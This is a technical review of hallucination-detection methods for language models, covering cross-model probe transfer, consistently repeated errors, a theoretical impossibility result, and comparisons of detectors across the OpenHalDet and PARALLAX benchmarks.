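In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on some models and tested them on others. When they padded the hidden states to a common length and applied a neural network trained on one model to another, the AUROC was 0.47 to 0.52, about the same as guessing. In a larger test on eight models, each from a family absent from the training data, SAPLMA averaged 0.51 to 0.52. Semantic entropy, which needs no training, averaged 0.69 to 0.72.

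Their own detector uses relationships within the hidden states instead of individual values. It divides each hidden state into blocks, treats every block at selected layers and tokens as a point in a network, and learns how similarities and distances between the points relate to errors. Training repeatedly sets one model aside and favours changes that also improve detection on that model. The detector's AUROC was about 0.8. Without setting models aside, the average AUROC on Llama 3.2 3B fell from 0.794 to 0.714. The method still needs labelled responses from several models, but none from the new one.

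Another solution is to translate between the two sets of coordinates. In *HalluWord*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this for models that answer questions about images. They trained a probe on one model, LLaVA, to flag hallucinated words. To reuse it on a second model, they passed the second model's responses through both models, matched the hidden states word by word, and fitted a linear map between them. Fitting the map needs no hallucination labels.

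They also trained a separate probe of a similar design for each of four other models. The reused probe came close to those probes on two of the models, with F1 scores of 53% against 55% and 56% against 58%. It did worse on the other two, with 47% against 53% and 42% against 54%. Token entropy scored below 30% on all four.

However, matching the two models' hidden states more closely doesn't always produce a better detector. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) moved probes between models, using unlabelled neutral text to align the hidden states. The probes screen prompts for problems such as safety violations. Flexible maps matched the hidden states more closely than simple rotations did, but the probes worked better with rotations.

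It is often easier to keep a probe on the model it was trained on and have that model read the other model's text. Obeso and colleagues' probes lost little accuracy this way. In Srey and colleagues' test on open-ended answers, an average of three benchmark probes scored 0.673 on Qwen3 8B's claims when it used that model's own internal states, and 0.694 when the smaller Qwen3 4B read the same text. A lookback-ratio probe scored only 0.441 when Gemma read Qwen's claims, but it was also near chance on Gemma's own. This approach also lets a developer keep the same detector when a vendor replaces the model being checked, although the new model may make different kinds of errors from those in the training labels.

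## Confident errors that repeat, and what labels add in theory

A score based only on how much a model's answers agree cannot distinguish a consistent error from a fact the model always gets right. Token probabilities have much the same weakness, because an answer that appears in every sample usually has a high probability.

A disagreement score can do worse than chance at detecting consistent errors. Suppose semantic entropy is 0 for 70% of a model's correct answers and higher for the rest, perhaps because some questions have several right answers. Every consistent error also scores 0, so it ties with 70% of the correct answers and scores below the other 30%. If each tie counts as half, the AUROC is 0.35, compared with 0.5 for chance.

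### How often models repeat an error

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered questions from TriviaQA and SciQ once at temperature 0 and 15 more times at temperature 0.5. A wrong answer counted as a consistent error if an entailment model judged that all 16 answers had the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of all errors.

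The number of repeated errors depends on the sampling settings. Answers resemble each other more at temperature 0.5 than at 1, so a higher temperature would probably make some of these errors vary between samples. Li and colleagues' figure of 12% for repeated hallucinations in Llama 3 8B is a minimum for their setting, because it leaves out errors that the model repeated in different words.

A model can also give a confident wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, then placed them in a longer prompt. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, are taking a test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. The researchers kept the cases where the model answered the longer prompt wrongly,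 and measured its certainty by the probability of the first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy.

At the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones for each measure, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, made this worse. About a fifth of wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the tuned version.

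Any threshold lets some errors through, so these could have occurred by chance. Simhi and colleagues therefore checked whether the two prompts produced confident errors on the same questions. For Llama on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by token probability, 27% of the questions in either set were in both, compared with under 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

Unlike misconceptions, which the study deliberately excluded, these errors disappear when the prompt is plainer. Rewording a question can therefore expose them even when resampling does not. Kim and colleagues treat a right answer under any tested wording as evidence that the knowledge is accessible without changing the model's weights.

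### Which detectors catch repeated errors

Tan and colleagues also tested detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They built two test sets, each with equal numbers of errors and correct answers. One set had only consistent errors, and the other had only errors that varied. An LLM grader labeled the responses, and its labels differed from those of a manual review on one response in 300. The table gives AUROCs over the four models and two datasets.

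| Detector | Consistent errors, average | Consistent errors, range | Varying errors, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.36–0.54 | 0.88 |
| Average token log probability | 0.56 | 0.46–0.63 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.53–0.75 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.91 |

Trained probes catch some consistent errors but miss many. A probe can use any difference between the hidden states for repeated true answers and repeated false ones, such as a sign that the subject is obscure. If a model represented a misconception exactly as it represents a fact, no probe on its hidden states could tell them apart.

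The probes had an advantage because their training sets, like their test sets, contained only consistent errors. To build such a set, a developer would have to label responses and also sample every question repeatedly to find the errors that recur. The study did not test a probe trained on an ordinary mixture of errors, which might do worse.

A detector's AUROC over all errors is the average of its AUROCs on consistent and varying errors, weighted by how common each kind is. With the averages in the table, semantic entropy would score 0.80 if 20% of a model's errors were consistent, and 0.63 if 60% were. A detector can therefore score well overall while failing completely on consistent errors, and its score may fall when a better model makes fewer varying errors.

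Consistent errors often differ between models. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read each question and answer, trained another probe on its hidden states, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores, choosing the weight on separate data. This raised the average AUROC on consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86 when training and testing used the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when testing used the other dataset.

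Part of the gain probably comes from the second model's greater knowledge, since it was larger than the first in all of these tests. In a separate test on Qwen2.5 7B's SciQ answers, adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and the 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best weighting gave no weight to the first model's hidden states.

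Labels are not the only way to get a signal. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, look for errors that a model has memorised but holds precariously. Their method, which needs open weights, takes the model's answer and computes a gradient $g$, the change to the weights of the last layer block that would make the main name in the answer more likely. It then adds random noise to the numbers that represent the question and computes the gradient again, as $g'$. The score is

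$$S=\lVert g\rVert\,\big(1-\cos(g,g')\big)$$

where the cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way. If $g$ has length 2, a cosine of 0.95 gives a score of 0.1, and a cosine of 0.4 gives 1.2.

Liew and colleagues kept only the questions on which five samples largely agreed. Their method had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.78 across two Llama models and three datasets, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy and 0.58 to 0.76 for its discrete version. The discrete version would score 0.5 if all the answers to each question had the same meaning, so the answers must still have varied somewhat in meaning, which makes this test milder than Tan and colleagues'. The labels came from BERTScore, which *The Illusion of Progress* found to be a poor guide to correctness.

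The theory behind the score assumes that the gradient without noise is zero, but then $S$ would be zero for every answer. Liew and colleagues also acknowledge that models may memorise rare facts in the same precarious way, so the method could flag true answers about obscure subjects.

### False claims that follow from other false claims

In long responses, one false claim often leads to more. *Reliability Scales Inversely* tested whether semantic entropy catches the later ones, using responses from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A verifier with web search marked the unsupported claims, and the study compared the first claim in each run of them with the rest of the run. Average entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims. For the largest model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. The later claims outnumbered the first ones by almost four to one.

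The paper's explanation is that a model conditions everything it writes on the text so far, including its own false claims. The model's uncertainty about the next token rises when the first false claim begins but halves within a token. The gap between its probabilities and those of a stronger model takes three to five tokens to halve. In responses that contained both supported and unsupported claims, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was also unsupported. The ratio was highest for the largest model.

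That explanation does not quite fit the entropy test. The 25 responses used for comparison all started from the original prompt, so they did not inherit the false claim. If a response invents a sister for a scientist and then says she had a career in law, the other 25 responses may never mention a sister. All 25 would then count as neutral towards the claim about her career, and the entropy would be 0, so the low scores may come partly from the scoring rule. The comparison also covers only false claims, so it does not show how well entropy separates them from true ones.

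*Reliability Scales Inversely* argues that SelfCheckGPT has the same blind spot because it also relies on the model's own output. The paper describes an implementation of SelfCheckGPT's grader version but reports no scores for it. That version penalises claims missing from the samples, so it might well flag the sister's career.

### Four kinds of error

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) classify errors by where the model went wrong in reaching an answer. They describe a question as activating competing associations, each of which leads to an answer.

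- **Knowledge deficit.** Even the right association gives the model no clear preference between answers.
- **Wrong knowledge.** The right association leads firmly to a false answer.
- **Context distraction.** The model knows the answer, but something in the prompt activates a stronger, misleading association.
- **Unstable inference.** Several associations or lines of reasoning are about equally strong, so small changes in sampling change the answer.

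In their example of distraction, a model must choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The clues are that the musician recorded for Warner Bros. and was not associated with the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with them, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chose Clapton, perhaps because it links Warner Bros. more strongly with him than with Stewart.

Wrong knowledge produces consistent errors, and a strong distraction can too, since every sample starts from the same prompt. To detect distraction, Tong and colleagues find the keyword that most affects the model's preference between its answer and a rival one, remove it, and measure the effect of the remaining keywords. Removing a misleading clue should let the model reach the right answer, whereas removing a decisive clue from a correctly answered question should leave the model undecided. A classifier trained on labelled responses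 turns these measurements into a score.

The next table gives the share of errors of each kind, followed by AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B. Each ScientistQA question requires a choice between two scientists, and the ScientistQA column covers only questions where a separate test showed that the model could recall the relevant facts. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| | ScientistQA, facts known | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
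|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | 15% | 37% | 21% | 24% |
| Wrong knowledge | 0% | 48% | 7% | 9% |
| Context distraction | 57% | 11% | 47% | 57% |
| Unstable inference | 26% | 2% | 20% | 10% |
| *AUROC:* semantic entropy | 0.518 | 0.708 | 0.503 | 0.752 |
| *AUROC:* SelfCheckGPT | 0.593 | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.765 |
| *AUROC:* SAPLMA | 0.671 | 0.840 | 0.719 | 0.869 |
| *AUROC:* keyword removal | 0.910 | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.919 |

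Tong and colleagues argue that the mix of errors explains which detector works best on each benchmark. The first column fits this well, but others do not. Keyword removal was designed for distraction, yet it did best on TriviaQA, where distraction was rare. Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT both measure disagreement, but on GSM8K one was at chance and the other was the best of the four. The researchers sorted the errors with a different test on each benchmark, and they warn that the shares are not strictly comparable. The four kinds help describe errors, but so far they are a weak guide to how a detector will perform.

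### Detection as a game

Trained probes did better than the label-free detectors in Tan and colleagues' tests, but that does not establish that labels are necessary. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove that in one idealised setting they usually are. Their work builds on a question that E. Mark Gold posed in 1967 and Dana Angluin developed around 1980: can a learner work out which language it is seeing from example sentences alone? A "language" here is just a set of strings. Karbasi and colleagues interpret it as the set of all true statements, and set up the following game:

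1. There is a numbered list of candidate sets $L_1, L_2, \dots$, which may be infinite. An adversary secretly picks one of them as the true set $K$. The adversary also picks $G$, the set of everything the model can output.
2. The adversary presents the members of $K$ one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed. Every member must appear eventually.
3. After each example, the detector may ask finitely many questions of the form "is $x$ in $L_i$?" or "does the model output $x$?"
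4. The detector then gives a verdict. The right verdict is "hallucinates" if $G$ contains anything outside $K$, and "does not hallucinate" otherwise.

The detector succeeds "in the limit" if all its verdicts are correct from some point on, even if it cannot determine when it has reached that point.

The first theorem states that a detector can succeed for every choice of $K$, $G$ and ordering if and only if a learner can identify $K$ in the limit from the same examples. One direction is straightforward because the detector can use any method that eventually identifies $K$. It takes the method's current guess and checks a growing list of possible statements for one that the model outputs but the guess excludes.

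The proof of the other direction builds an identifier from a detector. At step $t$, the identifier discards any of the first $t$ candidates that don't contain every example seen so far. It then runs the detector on each remaining candidate as if that candidate were the model's output, and guesses the first one in which the detector finds no hallucinations. Of the candidates listed before the correct one, the examples eventually rule out those that lack a true statement, and the detector eventually rules out those that contain all the true statements plus some false ones.

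Angluin had already worked out when identification is possible. Each candidate $L_i$ needs a finite "tell-tale" subset such that no other candidate containing the tell-tale is a subset of $L_i$. Few collections meet this condition.

### An example that defeats every detector

Suppose the true set is either all the whole numbers $\{1,2,3,\dots\}$ or the numbers up to some limit, $\{1,\dots,n\}$. A model that outputs every whole number hallucinates only if there is a limit.

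The adversary starts by presenting 1, 2, 3 and so on. If this continued forever, the true set would be all the whole numbers, so a successful detector must eventually answer "does not hallucinate". Suppose it does so after 12. The adversary now keeps presenting 12. The examples fit a true set of $\{1,\dots,12\}$, for which the model's output 13 is a hallucination, so the detector must eventually change its verdict to "hallucinates". The adversary then continues with 13, 14, 15 and so on until the verdict changes back, and starts repeating the latest number again.

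The detector fails in every case. If its verdict settles during a stretch of counting, the adversary counts forever, and "hallucinates" is wrong. If its verdict settles during a stretch of repetition, the adversary repeats forever, and "does not hallucinate" is wrong. If its verdict never settles, every number eventually appears, so the true set is all the whole numbers, but the detector never reaches a final answer. The adversary can plan the whole sequence in advance by simulating the detector.

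Angluin's condition fails here because the set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale. Any finite set of numbers has a largest member $m$, and $\{1,\dots,m\}$ contains that finite set but is smaller than the set of all whole numbers. If the candidates are instead the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, the smallest number seen eventually identifies the true set. That collection meets Angluin's condition, although Karbasi and colleagues present it as one that no detector can handle.

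Labels make detection possible in the second version of the game, where the adversary must present every possible statement, true or false, each with a correct label. The detector answers "does not hallucinate" until it sees a statement labelled false that the model outputs, and "hallucinates" from then on. If the limit is 12, the number 13 eventually appears with the label "false". The model outputs 13, so the detector switches permanently to the correct answer. If there is no limit, no false label ever appears, and the detector is right from the start. The second theorem is that the same argument works for every countable collection, meaning any collection that can be put in a numbered list.

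### How far the theorems reach

The verdict in this game concerns the model as a whole. One false statement among infinitely many true ones makes "hallucinates" the correct verdict, so a detector that always gave it would probably be right about every model in use. Practical detectors judge individual responses, and the theorem does not rule that out. A detector in the same game could judge any single statement from true examples alone by calling it false until it appears among them. This method would be right in the limit but useless in practice, because it requires waiting for a complete list of truths.

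The impossibility result is a worst-case result: no detector succeeds for every possible truth and every possible model. It does not imply that detectors are usually wrong. Karbasi and colleagues state that their results carry over to examples drawn at random, but the detector must still handle every candidate. A detector can have an AUROC of 0.8 on real questions without contradicting either theorem.

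The game also leaves out the information that self-consistency methods use, because the detector learns whether the model can output a statement but not how often it does. Adding probabilities would not help the detector in the worst case, because the adversary could choose a model whose probabilities were unrelated to the truth. Real models learn from text that is often true, so their confidence is related to accuracy, and unsupervised detectors depend on that relationship.

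The positive result requires that the labelled examples eventually include every false statement and contain no labelling mistakes, and it sets no bound on how long the deciding example takes to arrive. The successful strategy only looks for known falsehoods in the model's output, whereas a trained probe has to generalise from a few hundred labelled responses to new ones, which the theorem does not address. Karbasi and colleagues see their result as theoretical support for training with human feedback, but leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it can tolerate wrong labels. They also suggest studying detectors that judge whether a model's hallucination rate exceeds a set limit, which is closer to the question developers face.

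## How the methods compare in side-by-side tests

AUROCs from separate papers are hard to compare because each paper uses its own models, questions, prompts and labels. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, therefore treat a score as a measurement of a detector on a particular benchmark. They demonstrate the problem with 154 English responses in which several people had marked the hallucinated words. They treated one person's marks as a detector's output and scored them against a reference built from the other people's marks. When marks had to match the reference exactly, the average F1 was 0.288 against the words that most of the others had marked and 0.071 against all the words that any of them had marked. A metric that accepts any mark inside the reference gave 0.410 and 0.750, respectively.

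A fair comparison requires testing every detector on the same responses with the same labels. Two large studies did this in 2026. *OpenHalDet* tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, and PARALLAX, by Hussain and Kantarcioglu, tested 22 detectors, some of them on 12 models. Probes trained on labelled responses did best overall in both studies, but the two sets of results differ sharply for several individual detectors.

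### OpenHalDet: sixteen detectors on shared responses

*OpenHalDet* has each model answer the questions once and gives every detector the same answers. The main tests use Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. Detectors that measure disagreement share five extra samples per question, drawn at temperature 1. Each dataset is 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test data, with the same proportion of hallucinations in each part.

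An LLM grader labels the answers by comparing them with reference answers, and with known wrong answers if the dataset lists them. The main results exclude abstentions. The developers caution that people did not certify the labels. The labels for code deserve particular caution because the procedure has the grader read each program but does not run it.

The paper groups detectors by how much access to the model they need, and finds little difference between the groups. For Llama 3.2 3B, the average AUROC was 0.661 for text-only detectors, 0.665 for those using probabilities and 0.659 for those using internal signals. But the internal-signal group includes both trained probes and detectors that learn little or nothing from labels.

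The next table regroups the results by whether each method uses labels and averages them over the four models. The trained probes are SAPLMA, MIND, the semantic entropy probe, PRISM (which adds a prompt about truthfulness before reading the hidden states) and ICR Probe (which tracks how hidden states change between layers). *OpenHalDet* trains all five on true labels, although MIND and the semantic entropy probe originally used pseudo-labels. The ten label-free scores include both tested versions of SelfCheckGPT. The table omits HaloScope and CCS because *OpenHalDet* uses labels to tune HaloScope and to choose the direction of CCS.

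| Task | Trained probes, average | Label-free scores, average | Best trained probe | Best label-free score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.72 | 0.66 | SAPLMA, 0.78 | Self-evaluation, 0.73 |
| Answers from documents | 0.66 | 0.62 | SAPLMA, 0.75 | Perplexity, 0.69 |
| Summaries | 0.62 | 0.56 | PRISM, 0.66 | SelfCheckGPT (entailment), 0.63 |
| School mathematics | 0.71 | 0.70 | MIND, 0.79 | Self-evaluation, 0.79 |
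| Science theorems | 0.71 | 0.63 | MIND, 0.80 | Sample likelihood, 0.71 |
| Code | 0.62 | 0.63 | SAPLMA, 0.67 | Self-evaluation, 0.68 |
| Tool use | 0.80 | 0.67 | SAPLMA, 0.89 | Perplexity, 0.77 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.67 | 0.63 | MIND, 0.74 | Perplexity, 0.70 |

Self-evaluation asks the model to grade its own answer, much as P(True) does. Sample likelihood is the average log probability of the sampled responses. Choosing the best detector in each group after seeing the results makes both groups look better than they are. The effect is probably larger for the label-free scores, because there are ten of them and only five probes.

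On question answering and tool use, the best trained probe beat the best label-free score for all four models. The lead was largest on tool use, where the model must choose a tool and call it in a fixed format. But training on labels doesn't guarantee a good detector. ICR Probe averaged only 0.60 on question answering, well below the 0.70 for perplexity, which needs no labels.

Label-free scores came first on code for three of the four models, but the evidence is weak. On Llama 3.2 3B, self-evaluation beat SAPLMA by 0.77 to 0.73. That gap comes entirely from HumanEval, whose test set contained 33 programs. Self-evaluation scored 0.87 on it (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.97) and SAPLMA scored 0.78 (0.56 to 0.94). On the other code dataset, MBPP, they were nearly equal. A test set of 33 also implies only about 100 training programs, fewer than the 128 to 256 labels that Srey and colleagues'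 probes needed to become useful.

The mathematics results have a similar weakness. For Qwen3 14B, sample likelihood scored 0.83 and the best trained probe 0.79, averaged over GSM8K and SVAMP. Nearly all of this model's SVAMP scores are multiples of 1/675, which is consistent with a test set of five wrong answers and 135 right ones. Those five errors determine half of the mathematics average, and the probes probably had only about 15 errors to learn from. On GSM8K alone, an untrained method, perplexity, still led with 0.74 to MIND's 0.71, but sample likelihood fell to 0.66.

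Semantic entropy did surprisingly badly. It averaged 0.62 on question answering, compared with 0.79 in Farquhar and colleagues' tests, and scored only 0.50 to 0.55 on GSM8K. *OpenHalDet* used a different entailment model and half as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues did. It also appears to weight the samples by their total probability, without correcting for length.

Correcting for length could matter a lot for long answers. Suppose two samples of 100 tokens have different meanings, and their average log probabilities per token are −0.20 and −0.25. With a length correction, their weights are 0.51 and 0.49, and the entropy is 0.69 nats. Without it, the total log probabilities are −20 and −25, and the weights become 0.993 and 0.007. The entropy then falls to 0.04 nats, which would suggest near-certainty even though the samples differ in meaning.

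### Why no score falls below chance

None of the more than 500 AUROCs in *OpenHalDet*'s main results table is below 0.5. With so many weak detectors, some should have fallen below 0.5 by chance, and others because they tend to rate correct outputs as more likely to be hallucinated than actual hallucinations. Three of the six detectors in Cherif's smaller comparison fell below 0.5 for the second reason.

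According to *OpenHalDet*'s appendix on confidence intervals, the developers chose each score's direction using the full test set, which requires the test labels. An AUROC of 0.35 therefore apparently becomes 0.65.

Reporting AUROC in whichever direction looks better favours weak detectors, especially on small test sets. The HumanEval scores for Llama 3.2 3B are consistent with a test set of 10 programs in one class and 23 in the other. At that size, a random detector's AUROC would have a standard deviation of about 0.11, and reporting the better direction would raise its average to about 0.59.

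The rule can also hide a systematic failure. In PARALLAX, a score based on how much the model's internal activations vary had an AUROC of 0.27 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute this to myths that the model states confidently, which produce little variation. Reversing the score would give 0.73, but a developer without labels would not know to reverse it. The label-free results in *OpenHalDet* are therefore better than such a developer should expect.

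### A control that reads only the text

Hussain and Kantarcioglu suspected that many detectors score well because of how researchers build benchmarks. They used six datasets: HaluEval, MedHallu (medical questions), TruthfulQA, a set of legal questions, RAGTruth and HaluBench. They report that four of these put the ground-truth answer in the prompt. In such tests the model reads a prepared answer instead of writing its own, which is called teacher forcing.

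To measure how well wording alone can identify hallucinations, the researchers built a control that uses only text similarity and never looks inside the model. For example, if a prompt about Australia already contains the word "Canberra", a program could score "The capital is Canberra" above "The capital is Sydney" because its wording is closer to the prompt, without any information about geography. On HaluEval, the control's AUROC was 0.98. The researchers treat a detector's result as a possible artefact unless it beats the control by at least 0.05.

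The researchers' own probe, DRIFT, failed when they tested it on answers that the model had written freely. DRIFT is a supervised probe on the changes in hidden states between layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval but 0.62 on the freely written answers.

The leaked answers may not explain the whole fall. Servedio and colleagues' test of SAPLMA suggests that freely written errors can be harder to detect than invented ones. But other results also point to an artefact in HaluEval. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 for probes on HaluEval's question-answering set. In the same study, a measure of attention in the model's first layer scored 0.866 to 0.941, although so early a layer is unlikely to represent whether an answer is true. In *OpenHalDet*, where the models write their own answers to HaluEval's questions,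 SAPLMA scored only 0.68 to 0.86 on the four main models.

Prepared answers can also make good detectors look useless. Semantic entropy and EigenScore depend only on the question and the model's own samples, so if a dataset pairs each question with one right and one wrong prepared answer, they give both answers the same score and their AUROC is exactly 0.5. In PARALLAX, EigenScore scored 0.50 on HaluEval and MedHallu. Lee and colleagues also rule out direct comparison between tests on paired answers and Kossen and colleagues' tests on open-ended questions.

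The text control also misses cases where a detector learns from the question as well as the answer. A probe that recognises hard questions can score well without detecting anything about the response. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* argues that published scores partly reflect such shortcuts, which do not carry over to new domains.

The following table shows some of PARALLAX's AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, the only model on which it tested all 22 detectors.

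| Detector | Trained on labels? | HaluEval | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | Yes | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| MIND | No | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| HaloScope | No | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | No | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | No | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Text-similarity control | – | 0.98 | – | 0.77 |

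The main evidence for supervised probes comes from HaluBench, where SAPLMA and DRIFT both reached 0.91 and most label-free methods stayed below 0.70. Across all 12 models, SAPLMA averaged 0.88 on HaluBench and 0.71 on TruthfulQA, while SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.58 and 0.54.

SAPLMA's score of 0.54 on HaluEval in PARALLAX is puzzling. Similar probes had almost perfect scores in the study of quantized models, and a version of DRIFT that joins hidden states from four layers scored 0.95 in PARALLAX. If hidden states make it this easy to tell the correct prepared answers from the hallucinated ones, SAPLMA should probably have been able to do it too. The low score may be due to the choice of token or layer, so it is weak evidence about SAPLMA in general.

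### Conflicting figures in PARALLAX

Several of PARALLAX's figures contradict one another:

- **RAGTruth.** The conclusion gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for every method, but the results table has 0.78 for activation variance and 0.39 for PRISM.
- **The control on HaluBench.** The paper gives its AUROC as about 0.50 in one place and 0.77 in another. If 0.77 is right, text similarity alone covers about two thirds of the distance between chance and the best probes' 0.91.
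- **MedHallu.** DRIFT scores 0.55 in the main table and 0.89 in the table that verifies the highest scores.
- **TruthfulQA.** One table marks it as a dataset of prepared answers, while two appendices describe it as freely generated. Its 1,634 examples are exactly twice its 817 questions, which fits one right and one wrong prepared answer per question.

The transfer table raises further questions. It gives the AUROC of a DRIFT probe trained on one dataset and tested on another, again for Llama 3.3 70B. These are the results for four of the six datasets:

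| Trained on | Tested on HaluEval | Tested on TruthfulQA | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.640 | 0.602 | 0.507 | 0.725 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.517 | 0.595 | 0.522 | 0.586 |
| RAGTruth | 0.452 | 0.501 | 0.437 | 0.307 |
| HaluBench | 0.560 | 0.595 | 0.522 | 0.804 |

Some of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results conflict with their conclusion that probes transfer well between datasets of the same type (prepared or freely generated) but fail between types. They cite the score of 0.725 from HaluEval to HaluBench as an example of transfer within a type, but their table lists HaluEval as prepared and HaluBench as freely generated. RAGTruth and HaluBench are both listed as freely generated, yet a probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.307 on HaluBench, and one trained on HaluBench scored 0.522 on RAGTruth.

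Training and testing on the same dataset also gave lower scores in this table than in the main results (0.640 versus 0.96 for HaluEval, and 0.804 versus 0.91 for HaluBench). The table's results fit Srey and colleagues' finding that probes often fail on unfamiliar tasks, but they are too inconsistent to explain when this happens.

### Different detectors under the same name

Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B on TruthfulQA, so their results for this combination show where they disagree:

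| Detector | PARALLAX | OpenHalDet |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| PRISM | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| MIND | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| HaloScope | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| EigenScore | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Self-evaluation or P(True) | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Token probabilities | 0.51 | 0.66 |

The two largest gaps are for MIND and the semantic entropy probe, both of which *OpenHalDet* changed by training them on true labels. *PARALLAX* lists MIND as needing no labels and describes semantic entropy probes as predicting entropy. Its MIND result of 0.53 comes from a rerun with corrected official code. The two studies therefore tested different detectors under the same names, and the *PARALLAX* result is closer to a test of MIND's original unsupervised method.

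Labels are the most likely reason for these two gaps, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because *OpenHalDet* used the model's own answers and PARALLAX probably used prepared ones. *OpenHalDet*'s TruthfulQA test set was also small, with 154 answers for Llama 3.2 3B, so differences of several hundredths may be noise.

### The disagreement over RAGTruth

The studies also conflict on whether detectors work at all on RAGTruth, the collection of responses based on supplied documents. *PARALLAX* reports that SAPLMA and DRIFT scored slightly below chance. *OpenHalDet* reports scores of 0.70 to 0.78 for SAPLMA and 0.62 to 0.74 for perplexity, depending on the model.

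*Grounding Probes* trained a linear probe to detect hallucinations in RAGTruth's original responses, which six models had written and people had annotated. The probe used the hidden states of a separate "observer" model, which was given the source text, question and response. After training on 15,090 labelled responses, the probe had an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 on 2,700 test responses, depending on which of four observers was used. The AUROC was lowest on summaries, at 0.770 to 0.838.

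The study also compared other detectors on the same test responses. LettuceDetect, a text classifier trained on RAGTruth's labels, scored 0.864. Averaging its output with the best probe's raised this to 0.924. MiniCheck, an entailment model, scored 0.663. Asking the observer models directly whether a response contained unsupported content gave scores from 0.418 to 0.728, at least 0.166 lower than probing the same model.

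Pooling six models makes this test somewhat easier. About 10% of the responses from the two best models contained unsupported content, compared with an average of about 47% for the other four. A detector that only recognised whether one of the two best models had written a response would have an AUROC of about 0.68. The probe must detect more than that, since its AUROC was much higher and fell by only about 0.02 when the researchers left a model out of training.

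Earlier papers also reported good results on RAGTruth with single models. *Grounding Probes* cites 0.803 for SAPLMA and 0.809 for semantic entropy probes. PARALLAX is therefore the outlier, and its low scores are poor evidence that hallucinations in document-based answers are undetectable.

PARALLAX's weak result on RAGTruth may be partly due to limited training data, since its probes trained on at most 400 responses, but that should normally be enough to beat chance. The probes also may not have had access to the response. PARALLAX attributes the weak signal to cases "when no answer text is present to exploit". If that means the hidden states come from before the answer, the probes had to predict an error in advance, which is harder than recognising one. Label quality could matter too. Rerunning the probes on RAGTruth's original responses and human labels would help to separate these explanations.

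### Which language models the comparisons cover

The models in PARALLAX have 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral, Gemma and Phi families. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA seemed to work better on larger models, with AUROC ranging from 0.634 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.874 for Qwen2.5 72B. This pattern was much weaker on HaluBench, where SAPLMA's highest AUROC was 0.935, for Gemma 3 12B.

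*OpenHalDet* tested its largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, on seven datasets. A trained probe came first on all seven, but on three of them it led the best label-free score, either perplexity or self-evaluation, by 0.013 or less.

Neither comparison includes a closed model, so neither shows how these detectors would rank on the strongest current systems. The observer models in *Grounding Probes* need only the text, so the paper could test them on responses from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, but both systems are now old.

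Its results suggest that more accurate models could make detection harder in practice. At the default threshold, the best probe had an F1 of 0.763 on the combined responses of all six models. On the two models with a hallucination rate near 10%, its F1 was about 0.40, probably because precision falls when hallucinations are rarer.

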